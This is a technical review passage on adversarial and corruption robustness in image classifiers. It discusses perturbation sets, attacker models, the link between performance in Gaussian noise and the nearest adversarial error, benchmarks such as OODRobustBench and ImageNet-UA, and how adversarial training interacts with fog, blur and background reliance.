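Tramèr and colleagues also require that people can still recognise some class in the altered image, which rules out changes that only make the image unrecognisable. The ordinary adversarial test scores every altered image against the original label, so it counts a model as correct for keeping that label even when people now see a different class.

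An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. No attack can change its answer, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a more realistic case using MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Their classifier first turns pixels above 0.5 white and pixels below 0.5 black. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so the classifier withstands almost any L∞ change below 0.5. But someone could add strokes to a 1 in a grey just below the threshold, so that people read a 4 while thresholding removes the strokes and leaves the original 1.

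They also show that ordinary attacks and invariance attacks can find different failures in the same model. In an artificial task, a classifier had to distinguish points on two 500-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. It ignored ten of the dimensions but classified nearly 100% of test points correctly. An ordinary attack could make it misclassify any point on the outer sphere but none on the inner one. An invariance attack could move any inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the ignored dimensions, which did not change the classifier's answer.

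To test trained networks, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote a program that altered MNIST digits without using any of the networks:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, stretch and resize training images of other digits, and find the one closest to the test image.
3. For an L∞ attack, move every pixel of the test image towards that digit by up to 0.3.
4. For an L0 attack, which limits how many pixels change, copy over only the groups of pixels that matter most. The successful images needed about 26 changes out of 784 pixels.

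Forty people then labeled original and altered digits. The most common label changed for 55 of 100 images under the L0 attack and 21 of 100 under the L∞ attack. Counting only changes where at least 70% of people agreed on the new label, the figures were 48 and 14.

Tramèr and colleagues added a larger L∞ bound of 0.4 and checked how often networks agreed with people on the images whose label had changed:

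| Attack | Images whose label changed | Agreement, undefended network | Agreement, adversarially trained network (L∞, 0.3) | Agreement, Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The Binary-ABS defence has a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the 0.4 bound, but its labels matched people's on only 8% of these images.

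The comparison with undefended networks is less secure than it looks in the table. In the 2019 version, the undefended network also got all the L∞ images wrong, and it agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images, about as often as the adversarially trained one. In the later result, the undefended network was a ResNet-18, and its 33% is only seven of 21 images. Better evidence comes from networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with different L∞ bounds between 0 and 0.4. The larger the training bound, the less often a network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

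A correct certificate guarantees only that a network's answer stays the same within the bound, so the network can still be wrong when a change within the bound alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically altered images at that bound, including those whose label had not changed, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. People saw a different digit in 88% of these images, and the network agreed with people on 12% of them, about the same as guessing.

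Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault because MNIST is so uniform. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. Within MNIST, this count is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and L∞ changes of 0.4 barely affect it, but it presumably means little for handwriting in general. When they added small rotations and shifts during training, networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

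These bounds are far larger than the ones on RobustBench. At 0.4, or 102/255, an attack can raise a black background to 0.4 and lower a white stroke to 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks withstood changes that large. For other images, they cite studies in which L∞ changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. The usual limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are well below these, though some attacked CIFAR-10 images fool people even at 8/255. People are more likely to be fooled if researchers raise the bound to make the test harder, and some researchers had already proposed CIFAR-10 defences for 32/255.

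### What attackers are free to do

Security gives a different reason for choosing a set of changes: it should contain what an attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the constraints they face:

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
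| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Work on norm-bounded defences mostly assumes the first row or something close to it. But Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. An attacker may benefit from a subtle change, for instance because it escapes detection for longer, but can usually make an obvious one if that fails. For example, someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the video oddly or add a thick border, because viewers will put up with it.

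They apply the same test to a common motivating story, in which someone makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with a missing sign whether or not its classifier withstands small pixel changes.

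An attacker may not need to alter any inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it tends to lower clean accuracy. The drop in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured would reduce the average number of images needed to find an error from about 19 to about six.

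Gilmer and colleagues also tried larger changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ bound of 0.3. They altered only background pixels at least a short distance from any bright stroke, so the digit stayed plainly readable. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle and typically needed about six attempts to cause an error. A larger norm bound could not have covered the background changes without also including images of other digits.

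Goodfellow, who helped write the paper, disagrees with his co-authors' suggestion that a model that makes mistakes on more of the inputs available to an attacker should be easier to attack. He argues that how many inputs cause errors matters less than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A predictable error can be dangerous even if it is extremely rare among random inputs. He also thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model was worth using only if attackers following the norm-bounded rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

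### Whether small-norm robustness is necessary

Norm bounds remain in use largely because they are precise. A formula defines the ball, so different groups can run the same test and compare their scores. The formula is also simple enough to support the proofs behind certificates. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that norm bounds also let researchers test new inputs without asking people to label each one, because images near a known image can take its label. Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors had intended norm-bounded examples as a toy problem whose solution might also work on harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 simply optimised the norm-bounded score and did not seem to carry over to those harder problems.

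Croce and colleagues accept that small-norm robustness is not enough and call it "necessary but not sufficient". Part of this claim follows from the definition of worst-case accuracy. Adding more changes to a perturbation set can only lower the score:

$$S_1\subseteq S_2\;\Rightarrow\;W(S_2)\leq W(S_1)$$

An attacker who can make any content-preserving change to a digital image can also make the tiny changes inside the norm ball. A model's accuracy inside the ball is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against that attacker, provided the attacker can find the harmful changes. A model that scores 0% inside the ball will also score 0% against the attacker, but one that scores 70% could score anywhere from 0% to 70%.

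The argument assumes that every change within the bound keeps the original label. Croce and colleagues say that the standard bounds are chosen so that this holds, and at 4/255 the assumption is reasonable. It is false at the 0.4 bound on MNIST, where some allowed changes alter the label people would give, so a model that agreed with people would fail the test on those images.

A norm-bounded test also assumes that the attacker can make any change within the bound. Someone putting stickers on a stop sign cannot set individual pixel values in a car's camera, so they cannot make many of these changes. A car might be safe from that person even if its model scores poorly on the test.

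A secure system may not need a robust classifier either. Gilmer and colleagues mention a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone that checks a depth map as well as a picture of the face. A website can also ban a user after the first prohibited upload, which makes repeated attempts harder. Where nobody has a motive to attack, as with most wildlife cameras, a model can be useful even though a harmful change exists for every image. Robustness is necessary for a model that must be right about every recognisable input, and for one exposed to an attacker with precise control of its inputs, but not for every model that someone could safely use.

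### Replacing the norm

One alternative is to measure distance with a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity. DreamSim, a leading example, matches human perception much better than a norm does. But such networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack, so the measure can have the same weakness as the models being tested. Gilmer and colleagues suggest the simpler option of listing families of content-preserving changes and withholding some of them from training.

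Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, keep the pixels but also take account of a change's direction. They call their measure Projected Displacement. For an image x, it uses training images x̃ from other classes as examples of where a dangerous change would lead. The direction towards each one is

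$$u=\frac{\tilde{x}-x}{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_2}$$

The threat of a change δ is the largest share of the way that it moves x towards any of these images, measured against half the distance:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\,\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_2}$$

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the part of δ that points along u. Suppose an image of another class is at an L2 distance of 100. A change of length 60 straight towards it has a threat of 60/50 = 1.2, while a change of the same length that moves only 5 in that direction has a threat of 5/50 = 0.1, unless it points towards some other class. Random noise usually scores low because it is almost perpendicular to any given direction.

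An exact version of the measure would divide by the distance to the point where the true label changes. Nobody knows that distance, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Muthukumar and colleagues instead use half the distance to each of 50 representative training images per class. The changes below a given threat form a convex set, so an attack can quickly project a change back into it, as projected gradient descent requires. The sets defined by DreamSim lack this property.

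They illustrate the measure with four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all with an L∞ size of 240/255:

| Change | Projected Displacement | Still a rose hip? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 0.38 | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 1.30 | Yes |
| Change to another class | 3.16 | No |

The L∞ norm cannot distinguish these changes, whereas Projected Displacement gives the harmful one by far the highest score. But the main comparison treats a threat above 1 as high, and the motion blur also scores above 1.

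For that comparison, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, at five severities, to 5,000 photographs. On average, noise, blur, compression and occlusion stayed below the threshold, even at the highest severity. Many of these corruptions were as large in L∞ norm as replacing a photograph with one of a different class. Strong weather and digital corruptions, including changes to brightness and contrast, exceeded the threshold. The researchers explain that these corruptions remove most of the useful signal. They relied on their own inspection of the images, not on a study of what people could recognise.

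The harmful changes in this comparison were also easy to detect because each one replaced the whole photograph. Replacing a small object is harder to detect, because a change's threat cannot exceed its L2 length divided by half the distance to the nearest example from another class. Replacing the tennis ball with a strawberry was a change of length 23.2, so its threat could reach 1 only if such an example were within 46.4 of the original. At 224 by 224 pixels, that distance means a typical difference of 0.12 per value. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more, so the strawberry would probably count as safe under this measure.

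A variant that uses only the pixels inside the object's outline might do better. In one example, it lowered the threat of a change to the background from 1.4 to 0 and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. It needs a reliable outline for every image, which Muthukumar and colleagues obtained from a separate segmentation network.

Finally, they tested six robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, allowing only changes within both an L∞ limit of 16/255 and a limit on Projected Displacement. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% under the L∞ limit alone to 32% under both limits, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Some increase was to be expected, because the second limit removes changes from the set. The attack may also have missed harmful changes, because it searched the L∞ ball as usual and then shrank the result to fit the new set. As they define the test, the limit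 on Projected Displacement was also 16/255, or about 0.06. This is far below the threshold of 1, so the test excluded many changes that would count as safe in their own comparison. The L∞ limit also excluded most of the blur, compression and occlusion that Projected Displacement was designed to allow.

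## Whether robustness of one kind carries over to the other

Corruption benchmarks take much less compute than a good search inside a norm ball. If models that did well on one test also did well on the other, a developer could run only the corruption benchmark and infer how a model would do on the adversarial test. Ford and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a link, at least when the corruption is random noise.

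### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Suppose that all the images a classifier gets wrong lie on the far side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. This is exactly true of a linear classifier with two classes. If every pixel value of an image receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, as in randomised smoothing. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate in noise, μ, is the chance that this part exceeds d:

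$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the image. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for a photograph with 150,528 values. For the photograph, a 1% error rate in noise therefore implies an error about 167 times closer to the image than the noise typically reaches. On this account, small adversarial changes need no special explanation, because they follow from an ordinary error rate in noise.

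The formula also shows how little an average-case test can establish about the worst case:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 0.50 |
| About 1 in 10²³ | 1.00 |

A distance of 0.5, the L2 bound in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, requires an error rate too low to confirm with a few thousand noisy copies. At a distance of 1.0, the required rate is so low that a test running a billion noisy copies per second would take about four million years on average to find the first error. Real networks make errors far more often than this. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ up to 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images in the same noise.

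### How well the formula fits real networks

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate, and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. But each point in their plots is a median over 50 images, so the fit is better evidence about typical images than about individual ones.

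The formula was less accurate for individual images. For an image of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189, where the network classified the panda as a miniature poodle. For a CIFAR-10 image, it predicted 0.081, and an attack found an error at 0.159. (The error rate printed beside that example, 0.21%, would give a prediction of 0.115.) The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula. Its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise implied, so noise results would have underestimated how much adversarial training had helped.

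Part of the link between robustness to noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A half-space sets this limit because, among all regions that contain the same share of the noise, it has the fewest noisy copies close to it. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks and found that they were close to the limit.

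This theorem is about noisy copies of an image, not the clean image itself. A classifier that makes many errors in noise must have errors close to most noisy copies, but one that makes few may still have an error very close to the clean image. Making few errors in noise is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of worst-case robustness.

Even this limited link gives researchers a quick check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences whose apparent robustness came from masked gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved performance in Gaussian noise. Since the noise test uses no gradients, masking them cannot inflate its result. However, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a sound defence, also fails the check. It withstood small adversarial changes but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute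 to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Failure in noise is therefore a reason to test a defence with stronger attacks, but it doesn't prove the defence ineffective.

### Models that pass one test and fail the other

Other corruptions are less closely tied to the nearest error than Gaussian noise is, and a model can score a high average across all of them with almost no worst-case robustness. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured both on the same 706 models, 187 of which came from RobustBench or other published work. Its 23 dataset shifts are the 15 standard corruptions, four natural-shift datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The overall score gives the corruptions and the natural shifts equal weight.

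They ran an attack on the shifted images as well as on the ordinary ones. In terms of the worst-case score W(S), this replaces the test distribution D but keeps the set of allowed changes S. Each model needs 80 separate attack runs, one for the ordinary test set and 79 for the shifted ones, so Li and colleagues used an attack called MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. Four of their CIFAR-10 models, attacked within an L∞ bound of 8/255, illustrate the range:

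| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy, ordinary images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Large adversarially trained network | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Small adversarially trained network | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

CARD-Deck ranked first on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for common corruptions. Its shifted accuracy is 7.5 points higher than that of the large adversarially trained network, so a buyer who looked only at that measure would choose it, but an attacker could make it fail on 99 out of 100 images. The models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one method, but size is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

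The half-space formula makes the near-zero scores less surprising. If better training cut a network's error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 from 20% to 5%, the predicted L2 distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.08 to 0.16, while a change within the 8/255 bound can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. Large gains in average accuracy can therefore leave the nearest error well within the bound.

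A high adversarial score does not reliably predict accuracy on shifted images either. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on ordinary images and plain accuracy on shifted ones among the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models, and only a weak one on ImageNet. For example, one CIFAR-10 network with 66.2% robust accuracy classified 70.6% of shifted images correctly, while another with 64.7% robust accuracy classified 77.2% correctly. They attribute this to models giving up different amounts of clean accuracy for robustness.

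### Attacks on shifted images

The large adversarially trained network lost 17.2 points of plain accuracy on shifted images but 26.3 points of robust accuracy. A norm-bounded score measured on clean test images can therefore greatly overstate how well a system will withstand attacks in unfamiliar conditions. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models under L∞, 20 under L2, and 27 for ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, contrast changes lowered robust accuracy by 32 points and fog by 30.

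Li and colleagues also report that the most robust models lose the most under shift, and conclude that progress on the standard test brings diminishing returns. As with relative corruption error, this result depends on measuring losses in percentage points. Under the dataset shifts, the top network on their published list lost 26.3 points of robust accuracy and the bottom one lost 18.0, but the top network kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%, compared with 58%).

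A model's clean accuracy on ordinary images often predicts its clean accuracy on shifted images well, and the same is true of robust accuracy. For most dataset shifts, a straight line explained over 90% of the variation between models in both cases. Adversarial training also made clean accuracy under shift easier to predict. For CIFAR-10 with Gaussian or shot noise, a line explained almost none of the variation among ordinarily trained models and about 80% among adversarially trained ones.

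The line fits less well for noise, fog, contrast and a few natural shifts. The fit for these shifts worsened when Li and colleagues removed the weaker models, which suggests that the strongest models are the ones that depart from the line. This is a problem because those are the models people would want to deploy. One training method, HAT, ranked 22nd on ordinary images but 57th once the shifts and unfamiliar attacks were included. Its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with 9 for the average model, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

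The models were also tested against six attacks that were not used in their training. Robustness within one norm bound predicted robustness within another fairly well, with a linear fit explaining more than 70% of the variation. It poorly predicted robustness to most of the attacks that a norm does not bound, and for two of these there was almost no relationship on CIFAR-10. One of the two warps the image instead of changing pixel values independently.

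Li and colleagues extend the fitted lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images, and estimate that current methods could reach at most 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images under L∞ and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. A gain of ten points in robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images brings only about one point on foggy ones. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate far beyond any existing model, and the best models already deviate from several of the lines. Combining the two kinds of training has not worked so far. A method that used several attacks together with a technique for generalising across datasets reached 26.2% on shifted CIFAR-10 images, while a network of the same size with plain adversarial training reached 30.2%.

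### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Adversarial training does change accuracy under corruption, but in both directions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the pattern by the spatial scale of each corruption. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, as the brightness of a sky does, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail such as fur. For a corruption C and an image X, Yin and colleagues take the change C(X) − X, apply a filter H that keeps only the high frequencies, and compute the share of the change that remains:

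$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Fog and contrast changes have a low share. Noise has a much higher one, and so do many kinds of blur, because blurring removes fine detail. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on the broad layout of the image. This would help when a corruption damages the detail and hurt when it damages the layout. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, mostly fit:

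| Images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
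| Average over corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy under some corruptions only because it lowers accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained network is 7.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one under brightness changes, but its accuracy there is almost the same as on clean images. Fog, however, lowers its accuracy by 14.6 points relative to clean images, compared with 6.3 points for the ordinary network.

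The size of the contrast effect is less certain. Ford and colleagues report that accuracy at the highest severity was 85.7% for an ordinary network and 55.3% for an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network in the table averaged 82.3% over all severities, so it is unlikely to have scored 85.7% at the highest. The two studies must have tested different networks or different versions of the images.

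Whether adversarial training helps on this corruption benchmark depends on which average the researcher reports. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened the mean corruption error from 100% to 108%. This version of the metric divides the adversarially trained network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. In fog, the ordinary network's error was only 10.0%, so a rise to 27.4% gives a ratio of 2.7. In glass blur, error fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, which gives a ratio of 0.46, although the change in points was larger than in fog.

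To test their explanation more directly, Yin and colleagues added single waves of equal L2 size to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The two specially trained networks did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues also put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network trained without adversarial training. Accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur and fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast changes. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because removing high frequencies was enough to produce the pattern.

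The frequency account works less well at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which hold most of the information in natural images. The noise also lacks some of fog's effects, such as fading the object itself.

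Attacks can use whichever frequencies remain after fine detail is filtered out, so proposed defences that rely on this filtering, such as JPEG compression, may not stop them. When Yin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, the successful changes were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the content of natural images.

AutoAugment, which its designers tuned only for accuracy on clean images, improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations. Training on varied images evidently avoids much of the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog, though the network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one on perturbations at some frequencies.

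### The size of the training changes

The radius of the norm ball used in training matters as much as the type of corruption. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had mostly tested ready-made robust models, trained with the radii that suit adversarial benchmarks. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with a range of L∞ radii instead:

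| Training | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, radius 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training at the standard radius of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy enough to cancel its benefit under corruption. At one eighth of that radius, clean accuracy falls only from 95.1% to 93.3%, and accuracy under corruption rises by eight points. Yin and colleagues had earlier found a gain from standard adversarial training with a larger network, so the direction of the effect at 8/255 depends on the network and the training settings.

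This explains why studies had disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions, and it means that a developer has to choose which test to train for. OODRobustBench credits Kireev and colleagues with PLAT, which had 80.3% accuracy on shifted images and 0.1% robust accuracy in its comparison. Training against tiny worst-case changes can evidently produce a model that is accurate on corrupted images but has almost no robustness at the radius RobustBench uses.

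Surprisingly, L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy under corruption even though the best radius was only 0.1 and typical corruptions are more than ten times as long. Kireev and colleagues compare this with training on Gaussian noise, whose length in many dimensions is nearly constant at about σ√n. With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, almost every noisy image lies about 2.8 from the original, so training lowers the average loss on a thin shell but does not guarantee low loss inside it. A network they trained only on such images had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and did worse on cleaner images. Adversarial training did not have this problem because it covers the whole ball around each image. Adding noise to only half of the training images also largely solved the problem, and raised accuracy under corruption from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than the 83.4% from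 L2 adversarial training, but Gaussian noise is itself one of the test corruptions.

The gains are much smaller on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L∞ training and 48.4% with L2 training, while AugMix reached 52.3%. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius by its score on the test corruptions, although they report that choosing it on separate validation corruptions gave the same results. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved average accuracy for every group of corruptions but reduced it for fog and contrast individually.

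### Reliance on backgrounds

Corruptions such as noise and blur damage both an object and its background, whereas many natural shifts put a familiar object in front of an unfamiliar background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (NeurIPS 2022) that adversarial training can make these background changes more harmful. They call a feature "core" if it determines the answer, as an animal's shape might, and "spurious" if it only tends to occur with the answer in the training data, as a grassy background might.

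Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. If an attack may change the features by up to ε in the norm with index p, the largest squared error it can cause is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\leq\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The attack adds ε‖θ‖q to the size of the error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small q-norm. Suppose a core feature has a weight of 1, and a background feature that always equals it in the training data has a weight of 0. Changing both weights to ½ leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged. Under an L2 attack, where q is 2, this reduces the norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71. Relying partly on the background therefore makes the model harder to attack, but it also causes errors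 wherever the background feature no longer matches the core feature.

Under an L∞ attack, q is 1, so the norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Splitting the weight between the features leaves the norm at 1 and doesn't improve robustness, because the attacker can change every feature by the full ε. But if the background feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same predictions with a third of the norm. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where L2 training increased reliance on spurious features generally and L∞ training did so only when those features were larger in scale.

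They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with L2 attacks and half with L∞ attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy for both robust and ordinary networks. On ObjectNet, the fraction was lower for the robust networks. ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as the background, so this result alone doesn't establish that backgrounds are responsible.

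ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from random classes, and the difference in accuracy measures how much a network depends on the background. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger gap than ordinary networks. In the most extreme case Moayeri and colleagues describe, an L2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. A test with land birds and water birds on mismatched backgrounds gave similar results, with larger gaps for all of the L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones. The evidence that L2 training increases dependence on the background is strong, but the results for L∞ training, the more common kind on RobustBench, are split almost evenly.

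A norm-bounded test would not reveal this reliance because it leaves the large-scale background unchanged, and the reliance may even raise the score. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class, and varied how reliable the match was across the networks' training sets. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack on test images that kept the tint. The accuracy gaps between networks were up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Ranking these networks by adversarial score alone would therefore put first one that had learned to use the tint.

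## Searching for the worst fog, blur or warp

Researchers can also search for the worst case among visible changes, as ImageNet-UA does with fog and snow. Such a test can include harmless changes that a norm ball leaves out, such as a slight warp, but researchers need another way to limit how strong a change can be.

### How an optimised warp works

One of the attacks in ImageNet-UA, called Elastic, warps an image as if someone had printed it on rubber and stretched it. Kang and colleagues adapted it from an earlier attack. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it works roughly as follows:

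1. Give every pixel a small random arrow, made up of a horizontal and a vertical number. The whole grid has 100,352 numbers.
2. Smooth the grid so that neighbouring arrows point in similar directions. The warp then bends whole regions instead of scrambling single pixels.
3. Render the warped image by giving each pixel the colour that the original has at the tip of that pixel's arrow. If the tip falls between pixels, blend the nearest ones.
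4. Adjust the numbers in the grid with a step of projected gradient descent, which keeps them within a set limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then score the final image against the original label. The later version of ImageNet-UA uses 100 steps.

The search thus adjusts the parameters of an effect instead of the pixels. If A(x, δ) is the image that the program renders from photograph x with parameters δ, the perturbation set is

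$$S=\{A(x,\delta):\lVert\delta\rVert_p\leq\varepsilon\}$$

The norm now limits the parameters, so a small δ can produce a large change in the pixels. At an edge between black and white, for example, a half-pixel shift changes the blended pixel by 0.5, far more than the usual L∞ bound allows. The units of ε also differ between effects. Kang and colleagues set the medium strength at 0.25 for Elastic and 15 for Snow, and neither number can be compared with an L∞ bound such as 4/255.

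Other effects need only a different rendering program. For snow, the parameters set the brightness of each flake, and a filter turns the flakes into streaks. For blur, the parameters set how much each pixel of the sharp photograph is blended with a blurred copy, with some smoothing between neighbouring pixels. The search could blur a dog's face and leave the lawn sharp, whereas ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture.

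### ImageNet-UA and its score

The later version of ImageNet-UA has 19 attacks, each at low, medium and high strength. The core score uses eight of them, and researchers can use the other eleven to tune a defence or to test it more fully. Fog and blur are among the eleven, so the core score doesn't directly measure robustness to either, although fog was part of the 2019 score.

| Core attack | What the search adjusts | Attacked images that people labelled correctly |
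|---|---|---|
| Elastic | The displacement of each part of the image | 92.0% |
| Gabor | An overlay of striped noise | 93.4% |
| Glitch | Sideways shifts of the colour channels in horizontal bars | 80.2% |
| JPEG | The values in the compressed version of the image | 93.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours and borders of overlaid polygons | 93.0% |
| Pixel | How coarse each block of the image looks | 92.6% |
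| Snow | The brightness of each snowflake | 90.0% |
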